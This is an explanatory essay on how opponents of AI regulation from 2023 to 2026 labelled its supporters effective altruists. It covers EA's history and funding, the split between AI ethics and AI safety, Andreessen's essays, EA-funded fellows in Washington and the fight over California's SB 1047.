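# How supporters of AI regulation came to be called effective altruists

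## Effective altruism and what counts as a tie to it

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. It grew out of a campaign by Oxford philosophers to persuade people in rich countries to give more to the global poor and to choose charities by their results. Part of the movement later took up the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and its donors paid for much of the early work on those dangers. From 2023 to 2026, while American legislators were drafting laws on advanced AI, opponents of regulation called more and more of its supporters effective altruists. Some of those supporters were effective altruists or worked for organisations that took money from effective altruists, while others had no visible connection to the movement. Telling these groups apart requires some knowledge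 of the movement and a rule for what counts as a connection.

### From malaria nets to AI

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) likens the approach to a math problem of finding which cause saves the most lives per dollar. Much of the money went on bed nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, often on the advice of GiveWell, which researches charities. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), a sympathetic account, puts the number of lives saved through GiveWell at about 340,000, most of them young children's.

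Effective altruists choose between causes by three criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's main funder, defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how much philanthropic money already goes to it, and tractability as the extent to which more money would help. Lead poisoning scores well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, philanthropists used to spend only $10–15 million a year on it, and in Bangladesh blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric.

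AI also scored well, though the case for it was more speculative. If an advanced system could escape human control and kill everyone, hardly any problem could be more important, and in 2015 few donors funded work on it. Part of the movement also accepts longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. On that view extinction would be even worse, because it would also prevent all later lives. A more ordinary economic argument, which does not depend on any view about the far future, is that companies spend too little on safety because they benefit quickly from more capable systems while the risks fall mostly on other people. The main weakness in the case for AI work is that its effects are hard to measure. Coefficient Giving concedes that for goals such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism it relies more on judgement than on formal calculation, and the same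 difficulty applies to AI.

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. It started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and takes credit for having "jumpstarted" the field. Its own account therefore supports the claim that effective altruist money built up AI safety as a field. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

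Effective altruism is not only about AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Robinson has an interest in saying so, but the grants support his account: Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for work that GiveWell recommends. AI safety has also been growing more separate from effective altruism. Olvera writes that the field now has its own training programmes, and that many people enter them because they worry about AI, not because of effective altruism.

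### How the name became a liability

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was once the movement's most famous donor. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the writer Émile Torres (2026) traces the association to a 2012 lunch with MacAskill, who then became Bankman-Fried's moral adviser. The movement had grown steadily until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and the scandal badly damaged the movement.

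The other blow came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley saw the dismissal as an effective altruist coup. That view persisted even though the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it, and another of the four, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no known link to the movement. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. After that, people in the AI industry had a practical reason to avoid being associated with the name.

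### Who effective altruists are

Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. The most detailed data on them come from the *EA Survey 2024*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities conducted with 2,078 respondents. Forlini uses the survey to describe a membership that is 70% left-leaning and 68.8% male, with an average age of 32.4, and all three figures match the published results. However, Forlini wrongly attributes the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board, which carried the results.

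A more serious problem is that the effective altruists who answered may not resemble the rest. Rethink Priorities suspects that less committed effective altruists are less likely to take part. Participation has also dropped. The number of people who answered the question about gender fell about 41%, from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. Still, some results are so lopsided that they would hold even with a good deal of error. Only 4.5% of respondents placed themselves on the right, compared with 11.9% in the centre and 7.3% who chose libertarian. Three-quarters were white, and nearly half were vegetarian or vegan. These numbers suggest that conservative effective altruists exist but are rare, which is relevant when someone applies the name to conservatives.

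### AI safety and AI ethics

Outsiders often confuse AI safety with AI ethics. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. A safety researcher might test whether a model will deceive the people who oversee it, or whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus. AI ethics is work on harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance, labor exploitation and concentrated power. An ethics researcher might check whether face recognition fails more often on dark-skinned women, or find out what contractors earn for sorting violent images.

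People in both AI safety and AI ethics worry about very powerful companies that answer to nobody, and a law requiring developers to report serious incidents could serve both fields. But effective altruist donors put their AI money into AI safety subjects such as alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and control. This funding makes a historical link between effective altruism and AI safety easy to show, while a claim of such a link to AI ethics needs separate evidence.

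### Four ties

A person or group has a tie to effective altruism if at least one of these is true:

- They call themselves effective altruists.
- They hold the movement's distinctive beliefs, such as longtermism, or the view that donors should rank causes by the good each dollar does, wherever the beneficiaries live.
- They take money from the movement's donors, above all Coefficient Giving.
- They share staff or close associates with its organisations.

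Each section below puts the group it covers to these four tests.

The word "distinctive" keeps the belief test from including everybody. A wish to help others efficiently is too common to identify anyone, and fear of AI is now too common as well. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. People often use "doomer", a hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, as a synonym for "effective altruist". This is inaccurate because most of those worried Americans cannot be connected to such a small movement, and many effective altruists think catastrophe is unlikely. Olvera describes the people who put the odds of extinction above 50% as a loud minority within AI safety. MacAskill, who co-founded the effective altruism movement, found the best-known book on their side, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone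 Dies*, disappointing.

People and organisations often have one tie to effective altruism without the others, such as funding without shared beliefs. Coefficient Giving was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") campaign for more housing, and a housing campaigner can take its grant and think longtermism absurd. In 2022 it also awarded $150 million to a group of other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants in fields they knew better. OpenAI is a starker case, since it took the movement's money in 2017 and parted with the two directors linked to the movement in 2023. A grant shows that the donor liked the work, but not that the recipient shares the donor's beliefs. The size and purpose of the money still matter, because an organisation that gets most of its budget from one donor has reason to keep that donor happy.

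Believing in effective altruism without receiving money from it is just as common. In the 2024 survey, 15% of respondents gave "earning to give", or earning money in order to donate it, as their main career strategy. A software engineer who does this may be as committed as anyone in the movement and never receive money from it.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, both reject the label. He has repeatedly said he is not a member, and she told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology" (Curi and Caputo, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

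The other tests give a different result. Scribner reports that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors, though an investor, unlike a donor, expects a return. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that the company hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025. Karnofsky, who is Daniela Amodei's husband, had co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy.

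The disavowals should count for less than an admission would. After FTX collapsed, anyone running a company had a reason to avoid the name, so a denial is weak evidence of what they believe, whereas someone who accepts the label when it could hurt them is probably sincere. Some effective altruists complained that Daniela Amodei's answer was evasive. She has since given a fuller one, comparing herself to someone whose views overlap with a political ideology but who has no political affiliation. That seems about right for both siblings. Opponents are right that Anthropic has ties to effective altruism. Torres goes further and calls it "basically an EA organization", which is harder to defend because the company's investors also include Amazon and Google.

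Agreeing with effective altruists about a bill is not a tie to effective altruism. People back the same law for different reasons, and if supporting regulation were enough to make someone an effective altruist, the claim that effective altruists are behind AI regulation would be true by definition and impossible to test. That rule would also count Torres, who considers effective altruism a dangerous cult, as an effective altruist, because Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, wants newly elected Democrats to deal urgently with "the out-of-control AI race". Rich donors can manufacture agreement by paying groups to campaign, but the money test will catch those grants.

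### Direct labelling and labelling by implication

Opponents of regulation have used the name in two ways. Direct labelling means calling a named person or group effective altruist, or a front for effective altruists. For example, a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 listed Dario Amodei among the people who built effective altruism's network. Labelling by implication means saying that effective altruists are behind a bill or a movement, which applies the label to everyone involved without naming them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, did this with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which, according to Scribner, includes organisations linked to effective altruism that push for tougher AI rules.

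A direct label is easier to check than an implied one, because the person can answer it and a reporter can look for the four ties. An implied label can rest on true statements, since some organisations that campaign for AI rules do take Coefficient Giving's money. The audience is left to assume that the bill's other supporters are effective altruists too, and a union or parents' group among them has no direct accusation to deny. Counting only direct labels would miss these cases, but counting every complaint about effective altruists would overstate them, since a critic may mean only the donors. The wording usually settles it. A speaker labels everyone in a campaign by presenting the whole of it as an effective altruist campaign, but not by saying that effective altruists are among a bill's supporters.

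## 2023: AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers treated as one camp

AI ethics researchers were criticising effective altruism before most opponents of AI regulation took notice of it. They thought the movement's donors had distorted research, and that talk of human extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. In 2023, as Congress began to consider AI laws, the investor Marc Andreessen put these researchers in the same camp as the AI safety researchers they had been arguing with. That year, reporters also traced effective altruist money into congressional offices. They accused the movement of protecting big AI companies from regulation, but opponents of regulation soon used their stories.

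### The quarrel between AI ethics and effective altruism

Effective altruism's best-known critic in AI ethics is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team. Google fired her in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The paper came out in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Her co-authors included Margaret Mitchell, who led the Google team with her, and the linguist Emily Bender.

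In late 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, Gebru argued in a *Wired* essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, that the movement's influence on research had created a race to develop harmful AI systems. The movement's donors did help to fund OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both now in that race. But it is harder to show that the race would not have happened without those donors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than thirty times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, and Google was building large models with its own money.

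The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter, in which the signatories also ask governments to impose a moratorium if the labs will not act quickly. The letter cites research including *Stochastic Parrots*.

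Gebru, Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter. Gebru complained, in a post that ForkLog quotes, that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say". They had warned in the paper that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" were among the biggest harms of language models, and the letter made such claims. Fortune (2023) reported that Bender thought the letter fed the hype about AI even as it warned of the dangers. Mitchell, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the letter's priorities in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

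The four listed authors then published a joint statement, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They blamed AI's harms on the people and corporations that deploy it, and wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

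They also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation. So researchers who wanted AI regulated were attributing an AI policy proposal to longtermists months before Andreessen wrote about the subject. They had grounds for this, since the institute had received some of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), although Reuters names the Musk Foundation as a major donor. But they did not treat everyone who signed the institute's letter as a longtermist. They wrote that they expected such a letter from the institute but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it.

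Gebru and the writer Émile Torres developed the criticism in a 2024 paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these overlapping ideologies drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They also argue that the ideologies descend partly from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says that eugenics was her main interest in the bundle. Torres explains that the acronym saved them from listing several ideologies after every name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists,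 and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

Shared offices and founders are good evidence that people belong to the same social network, but much weaker evidence that they agree. A GiveWell donor who pays for malaria nets need not have an opinion about AGI, and the bundle includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to ban it.

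### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 the firm published his 7,000-word essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

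Andreessen discusses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, destroy jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He thinks only the last is justified, and that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He also stretches the word "doomer" to cover people worried about hate speech or jobs.

Andreessen explains the politics of AI regulation with an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from selling illegal liquor. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers want regulation to protect them from competition and leave them with a cartel. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm is probably a bootlegger too. It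 is fair to consider who pays a critic, but the same concern applies to Andreessen, a venture capitalist who earns money when AI companies grow.

In this argument, Andreessen treats AI ethics and AI safety as one group, describing "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" as a single profession whose members are "paid to be doomers". He later says, incorrectly, that concern about social harms is fairly recent and "branched off" from the movement worried about extinction. Research on discrimination by software grew out of civil rights and computer science, and by 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. He also says that "alignment" is the word used by people worried about social harms, although safety researchers had popularised it.

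Andreessen had some excuse for confusing the two groups. By 2023 AI companies were using methods from alignment research to stop chatbots from producing slurs, and they called the result "safety". A user whose chatbot refused a request could not tell which field was responsible. But Andreessen knew there was friction between the groups. He mentions that the original safety researchers were frustrated that the meaning of their terms had drifted, and that they wanted to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism".

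He never mentions effective altruism in the essay. He comes closest in a passage that describes AI risk as an apocalyptic cult and says its wealthy donors had included Sam Bankman-Fried. Readers who knew the movement would have understood the reference, but most people would have learned only that the fraudster from FTX had paid for AI panic.

In October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, so it did not repeat the accusation about paid doomers. But its list of bad ideas was much longer. It described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology under twelve names, among them "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "de-growth". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called this "a literal enemies list" and said it spoiled a powerful argument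 about the lives that AI could save.

Someone could cite any of the twelve ideas as a reason to slow a technology down. An investor who thinks delay is the main danger will see little difference between a regulator who holds up a product because it might discriminate and one who holds it up because it might escape control. Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". On those premises it is reasonable to oppose everything on the list, but that doesn't mean the twelve ideas belong to one campaign. Seven months earlier, prominent people in tech ethics had publicly rejected a letter about existential risk.

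The manifesto does not name effective altruism either, but it alludes to it. The first two "patron saints" in its closing list are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, the online names of two founders of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress whose name plays on effective altruism. Some of Andreessen's beliefs are close to longtermism. He wants a human population of 50 billion or more, with descendants living among the stars. Gebru finds such visions repellent, so on this point Andreessen has more in common with longtermists than she does.

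Other writers named people from both groups and lumped them together. Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, put Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear that AI will kill everyone, into one "cottage industry of anti-AI zealotry". It also treated Gebru as the press's leading voice on AI safety. But it accused her of zealotry, not effective altruism.

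### Effective altruist money in Washington

In October 2023 the *Politico* reporter Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) gives the details in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three chief allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed that AI developers should need a licence. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

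The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets non-profits pay for fellows in Congress and the federal government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, one of the organisations behind the placements, places AI staff in agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.

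Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found a similar pattern outside government. Several new AI think tanks had opened within a few months, and most had links to effective altruism:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance.
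- The Center for AI Safety, another Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation relied on its co-founder, Eric Gastfriend, who said he was paying for it all himself. He had also co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard.
- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Its founder, Daniel Colson, had once helped run a project to start effective altruist groups at every college, but had since tried to distance himself from the movement.

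Critics who suspected a network were right that one existed, but a list of grants is not enough to identify ties to it. In the last two cases, neither organisation was known to take the movement's money, yet both founders had been organisers in the movement.

It is less clear how much the network achieved. A fellow in a senator's office can draft questions and recommend experts, but the senator decides how to vote. In December Bordelon reported that Google and Microsoft were also among the funders of key congressional staff working on AI. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI was larger, at more than $330 million, but it covered several years and included research.

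The accusation in these stories was that effective altruists were helping the big AI companies. The critics in *Politico*'s story feared that a focus on distant catastrophes would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Lazzaro described the fellowships as Silicon Valley's attempt to sway the government from the inside. The accusation had some basis, because the movement's donors had backed OpenAI and Anthropic, and a licensing system might suit companies that could afford the lawyers. Three years later, the movement's opponents in the Trump administration accused it of wanting to cripple American AI, which was nearly the opposite charge.

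The two accusations can both be true of the same law, because a costly rule could hurt the whole industry and still help the largest companies by hurting their smaller rivals more. Andreessen made versions of both in June 2023, when he accused the sincere believers of wanting to ban AI and the cynics of wanting a cartel. But when both are made about what the same donors want, evidence for one counts against the other. The 2023 version also led to a different remedy, since many of those who made it wanted Congress to regulate AI companies sooner and more strictly.

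### From Politico's reporting to a complaint about censorship

People who wanted less regulation soon used Bordelon's reporting. In December 2023 he wrote about the part that the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government, played in President Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used that story in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, especially for the section that required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. By Cruz's count, the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress.

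The ties Cruz listed were mostly real. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. Matheny sat on Horizon's board and had been a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. The former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, whom Cruz called an "effective altruism advocate", worked part-time for RAND. But Cruz wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

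Cruz repeated the 2023 complaint that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies" and added a new one, that the order was a plan for censorship. He called the government's safety standards "woke" and tied them to research on misinformation. Misinformation and bias are mainly subjects for AI ethics, so in the letter he connected ethics work to a story about effective altruist funding.

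The overlap was real. Vice President Kamala Harris had deliberately defined AI risks to include threats to all humanity as well as threats to individuals and vulnerable communities, and RAND worked on both advanced AI and misinformation. But the payments Cruz cited came from separate sources. Open Philanthropy's $16 million was for risks from advanced AI, while the misinformation contracts came from the Department of Homeland Security. His letter contains no evidence that effective altruists paid for the misinformation work, which he disliked most.

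### Shared demands and real conflicts

Opponents of regulation could also point out that the two camps often asked for the same laws. Besides the pause, the March 2023 letter called for independent audits, watermarks, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic media and be accountable for what their systems produce. A company that opposed all these rules had little reason to distinguish between the camps.

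Ethics and safety researchers agree less on the details of regulation, and one conflict is over which systems to cover. Safety proposals usually target the most powerful models, as the pause letter did with systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful" meant. A program that screens job applicants or flags welfare claims for fraud may need very little computing power, so a law limited to giant models would miss many of the systems that ethics researchers worry about. But if the law covered every such program, inspectors would have to divide their time among thousands of products that pose no risk of catastrophe.

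Audits raise a similar problem. The two camps would have auditors look for different things, so a model could pass a safety audit and fail an ethics audit, or the reverse.

The camps also tend to disagree about open models. Many safety researchers are wary of letting anyone download a very capable model, because the developer cannot take it back if criminals misuse it. Many ethics researchers like open models because outsiders can inspect them and because they reduce the control a few large companies have over AI.

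The two groups disagree most about whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms. Legislators have limited time, and a hearing on rogue AI takes up time that could go to one on wage theft. But Biden's executive order covered dangerous models as well as civil rights and workers, so work on one agenda did not prevent work on the other. The order is a single case, and an executive order does not compete for floor time in Congress, but a strict trade-off seems unlikely given this example.

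### Do AI ethics researchers have ties to effective altruism?

The leading AI ethics researchers fail all four tests. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell do not call themselves effective altruists, and Gebru has dismissed both the movement and longtermism much more rudely than Andreessen did. Their beliefs are also far from the movement's distinctive ones, because they are first concerned with the people AI affects now and regard much of the talk about superhuman machines as marketing.

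There is no sign of the movement's money either. Gebru's institute started with grants from older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. The closest personal tie is Gebru's co-author Torres, a former longtermist who left the movement, now campaigns against it, and hardly represents it. In a field this large, some researchers have probably taken an Open Philanthropy grant or worked with safety researchers, and they would need checking one by one. But a few such cases would not make AI ethics a branch of effective altruism.

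Neither Andreessen nor Cruz directly called AI ethics researchers effective altruists. Andreessen came closest to implying it in his June essay, which presents concern about social harms as an offshoot of a cult whose donors included Bankman-Fried. His manifesto only puts "tech ethics" on the same list as "existential risk". Cruz applied the words "effective altruism" to McCauley alone, although he suggested in his letter that work on misinformation was part of the same operation. In 2023 the usual name for the combined camp was "doomers", which already covered people who had argued that spring against the doomers' best-known letter.

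## 2024: Unions, artists and a state senator in the fight over California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks. Opponents of regulation now had a particular set of supporters to attack, and several explicitly mentioned effective altruism, which Andreessen had only hinted at. They had some reason to, because a group funded by effective altruists had helped write the bill. But by the time the governor decided on it, its supporters also included five labor organisations, the country's largest feminist group and more than a hundred people from Hollywood.

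### What the bill required and why it failed

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training it, and assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" before releasing it. Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers could not have put a model on the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

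Wiener softened the bill in August. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reports that he dropped a planned state regulator and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe happened. He told KQED he did this largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom.

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping the legislator draft it and then campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the Center for AI Safety, the think tank that registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, had set up to lobby for it; Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, part of a progressive non-profit that wants the gains from AI shared widely.

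The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

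Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view. But a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made much the same complaint in April, telling the state Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill ignored the risks of "small but malicious models". The Chamber wanted to stop the bill and had an interest in any objection that might work, but many AI ethics researchers also had reason to doubt a law limited to giant models. According to the California State Senate, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto to advise on rules for advanced models. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which is now law.

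### Whom the opponents called effective altruists

Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a startup incubator that lobbied against SB 1047. In the summer of 2024, someone posted a list of organisations with effective altruist ties that supported the bill, including some that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds. Tan replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, describes this as a dismissive swipe at the movement. The label fit the groups on the list, since they did have such ties. A reader could also take Tan to mean that the whole bill was an effective altruist project, but such a short reply is weak evidence that he meant that.

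Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a much longer case that August in a Pirate Wires article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He called the Center for AI Safety "Effective Altruism-based" and wrote that it had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also wrote that when ChatGPT came out, doomers, "largely drawn from and funded by the Effective Altruist community", led almost every AI policy group. He described the movement's "longstanding influence over Wiener" and concluded that the senator's position on AI was "the same as EA's", but he did not call Wiener an effective altruist.

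Much of what Ball wrote about the Center for AI Safety is accurate. It had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, was closely involved with the bill. Hendrycks had also co-founded a company that might have sold compliance services under the new law. After Pirate Wires reported his stake in the company, he announced that he would give it up. Alexander, who was on the other side of the debate, agrees that much of the bill's detail came from its sponsors.

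Ball exaggerated when he claimed that "almost all other relevant parties outside the Effective Altruism community" opposed the bill. The Iron Workers' state council had supported it since April. By June, so had the Latino Community Foundation and SEIU California, the state branch of a service workers' union with nearly two million members. Ball seems to have treated these organisations as irrelevant, because he named no union among the bill's supporters. His article gave the impression that the bill had hardly any supporters outside the movement, apart from politicians the movement had influenced.

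An essay on the website From the New World went further. Its author, another opponent of the bill, defined AI safety as "The fusion of Effective Altruism and pre-existing political interests to control AI." This is a clear case of labelling by implication, since a union that supported SB 1047 would count as one of the "pre-existing political interests", and so as part of a fusion with effective altruism, whatever its reasons. Even under this definition, though, those interests existed before effective altruists arrived and had their own aims.

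Ball was right that the opposition was broad. It included Andreessen, whose firm led the campaign with Y Combinator. Fortune (2024) reported that both firms and OpenAI had registered lobbyists working on the bill. Google and Meta wrote letters against it. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's newsletter, listed academics from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California among the opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", warned that the bill would hurt open models. She had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen's firm, and Newsom later chose her to help lead his expert group.

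The Democratic opponents were harder to dismiss as investors protecting their money. They included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from Silicon Valley, and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Alexander speculates that she may have had less flattering motives, such as her investments and her daughter's possible rivalry with Wiener for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi did not become an accelerationist by agreeing about one bill with Andreessen, who supported Donald Trump, and a union likewise did not become effective altruist by agreeing about it with the Center for AI Safety.

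### Was Wiener an effective altruist?

Wiener gave ordinary political reasons for the bill. In Assembly committee testimony transcribed by CalMatters, he listed support for "competition and innovation in AI" first among its purposes. At another hearing, also recorded by CalMatters, he argued that California had to lead until there was a binding national law. His written statement for the bill cited "hard lessons learned over the last decade" about letting new technology grow unchecked. He later called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations".

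He did not mention effective altruism in that written statement or in his response to the veto. He told Goldman that the fight resembled the gang war in *West Side Story* and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". He also published a letter accusing Y Combinator and Andreessen's firm of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about the bill.

People close to the movement did help bring AI risk to Wiener's attention. Alexander writes that his former girlfriend was asked to explain the subject to a state senator, and learned a few months later that he had taken it to heart. Alexander also quotes a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. A lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, whom Ball quotes, said the center set up its lobbying arm after "getting lots of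 inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. A senator who takes an interest and asks experts for advice is less sinister than one whom donors have groomed for years, although the experts Wiener found did come from one small community.

Ball's evidence for longer influence on Wiener comes from housing. Wiener has championed the YIMBY movement since at least 2018. By Ball's count, Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main donor, had given YIMBY groups about $5 million, including $500,000 to California YIMBY before that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The grants show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy had an ally in common, but not that he took his views on AI from it. Wiener also had his own reason to work on housing, since he represents San Francisco, where it is expensive.

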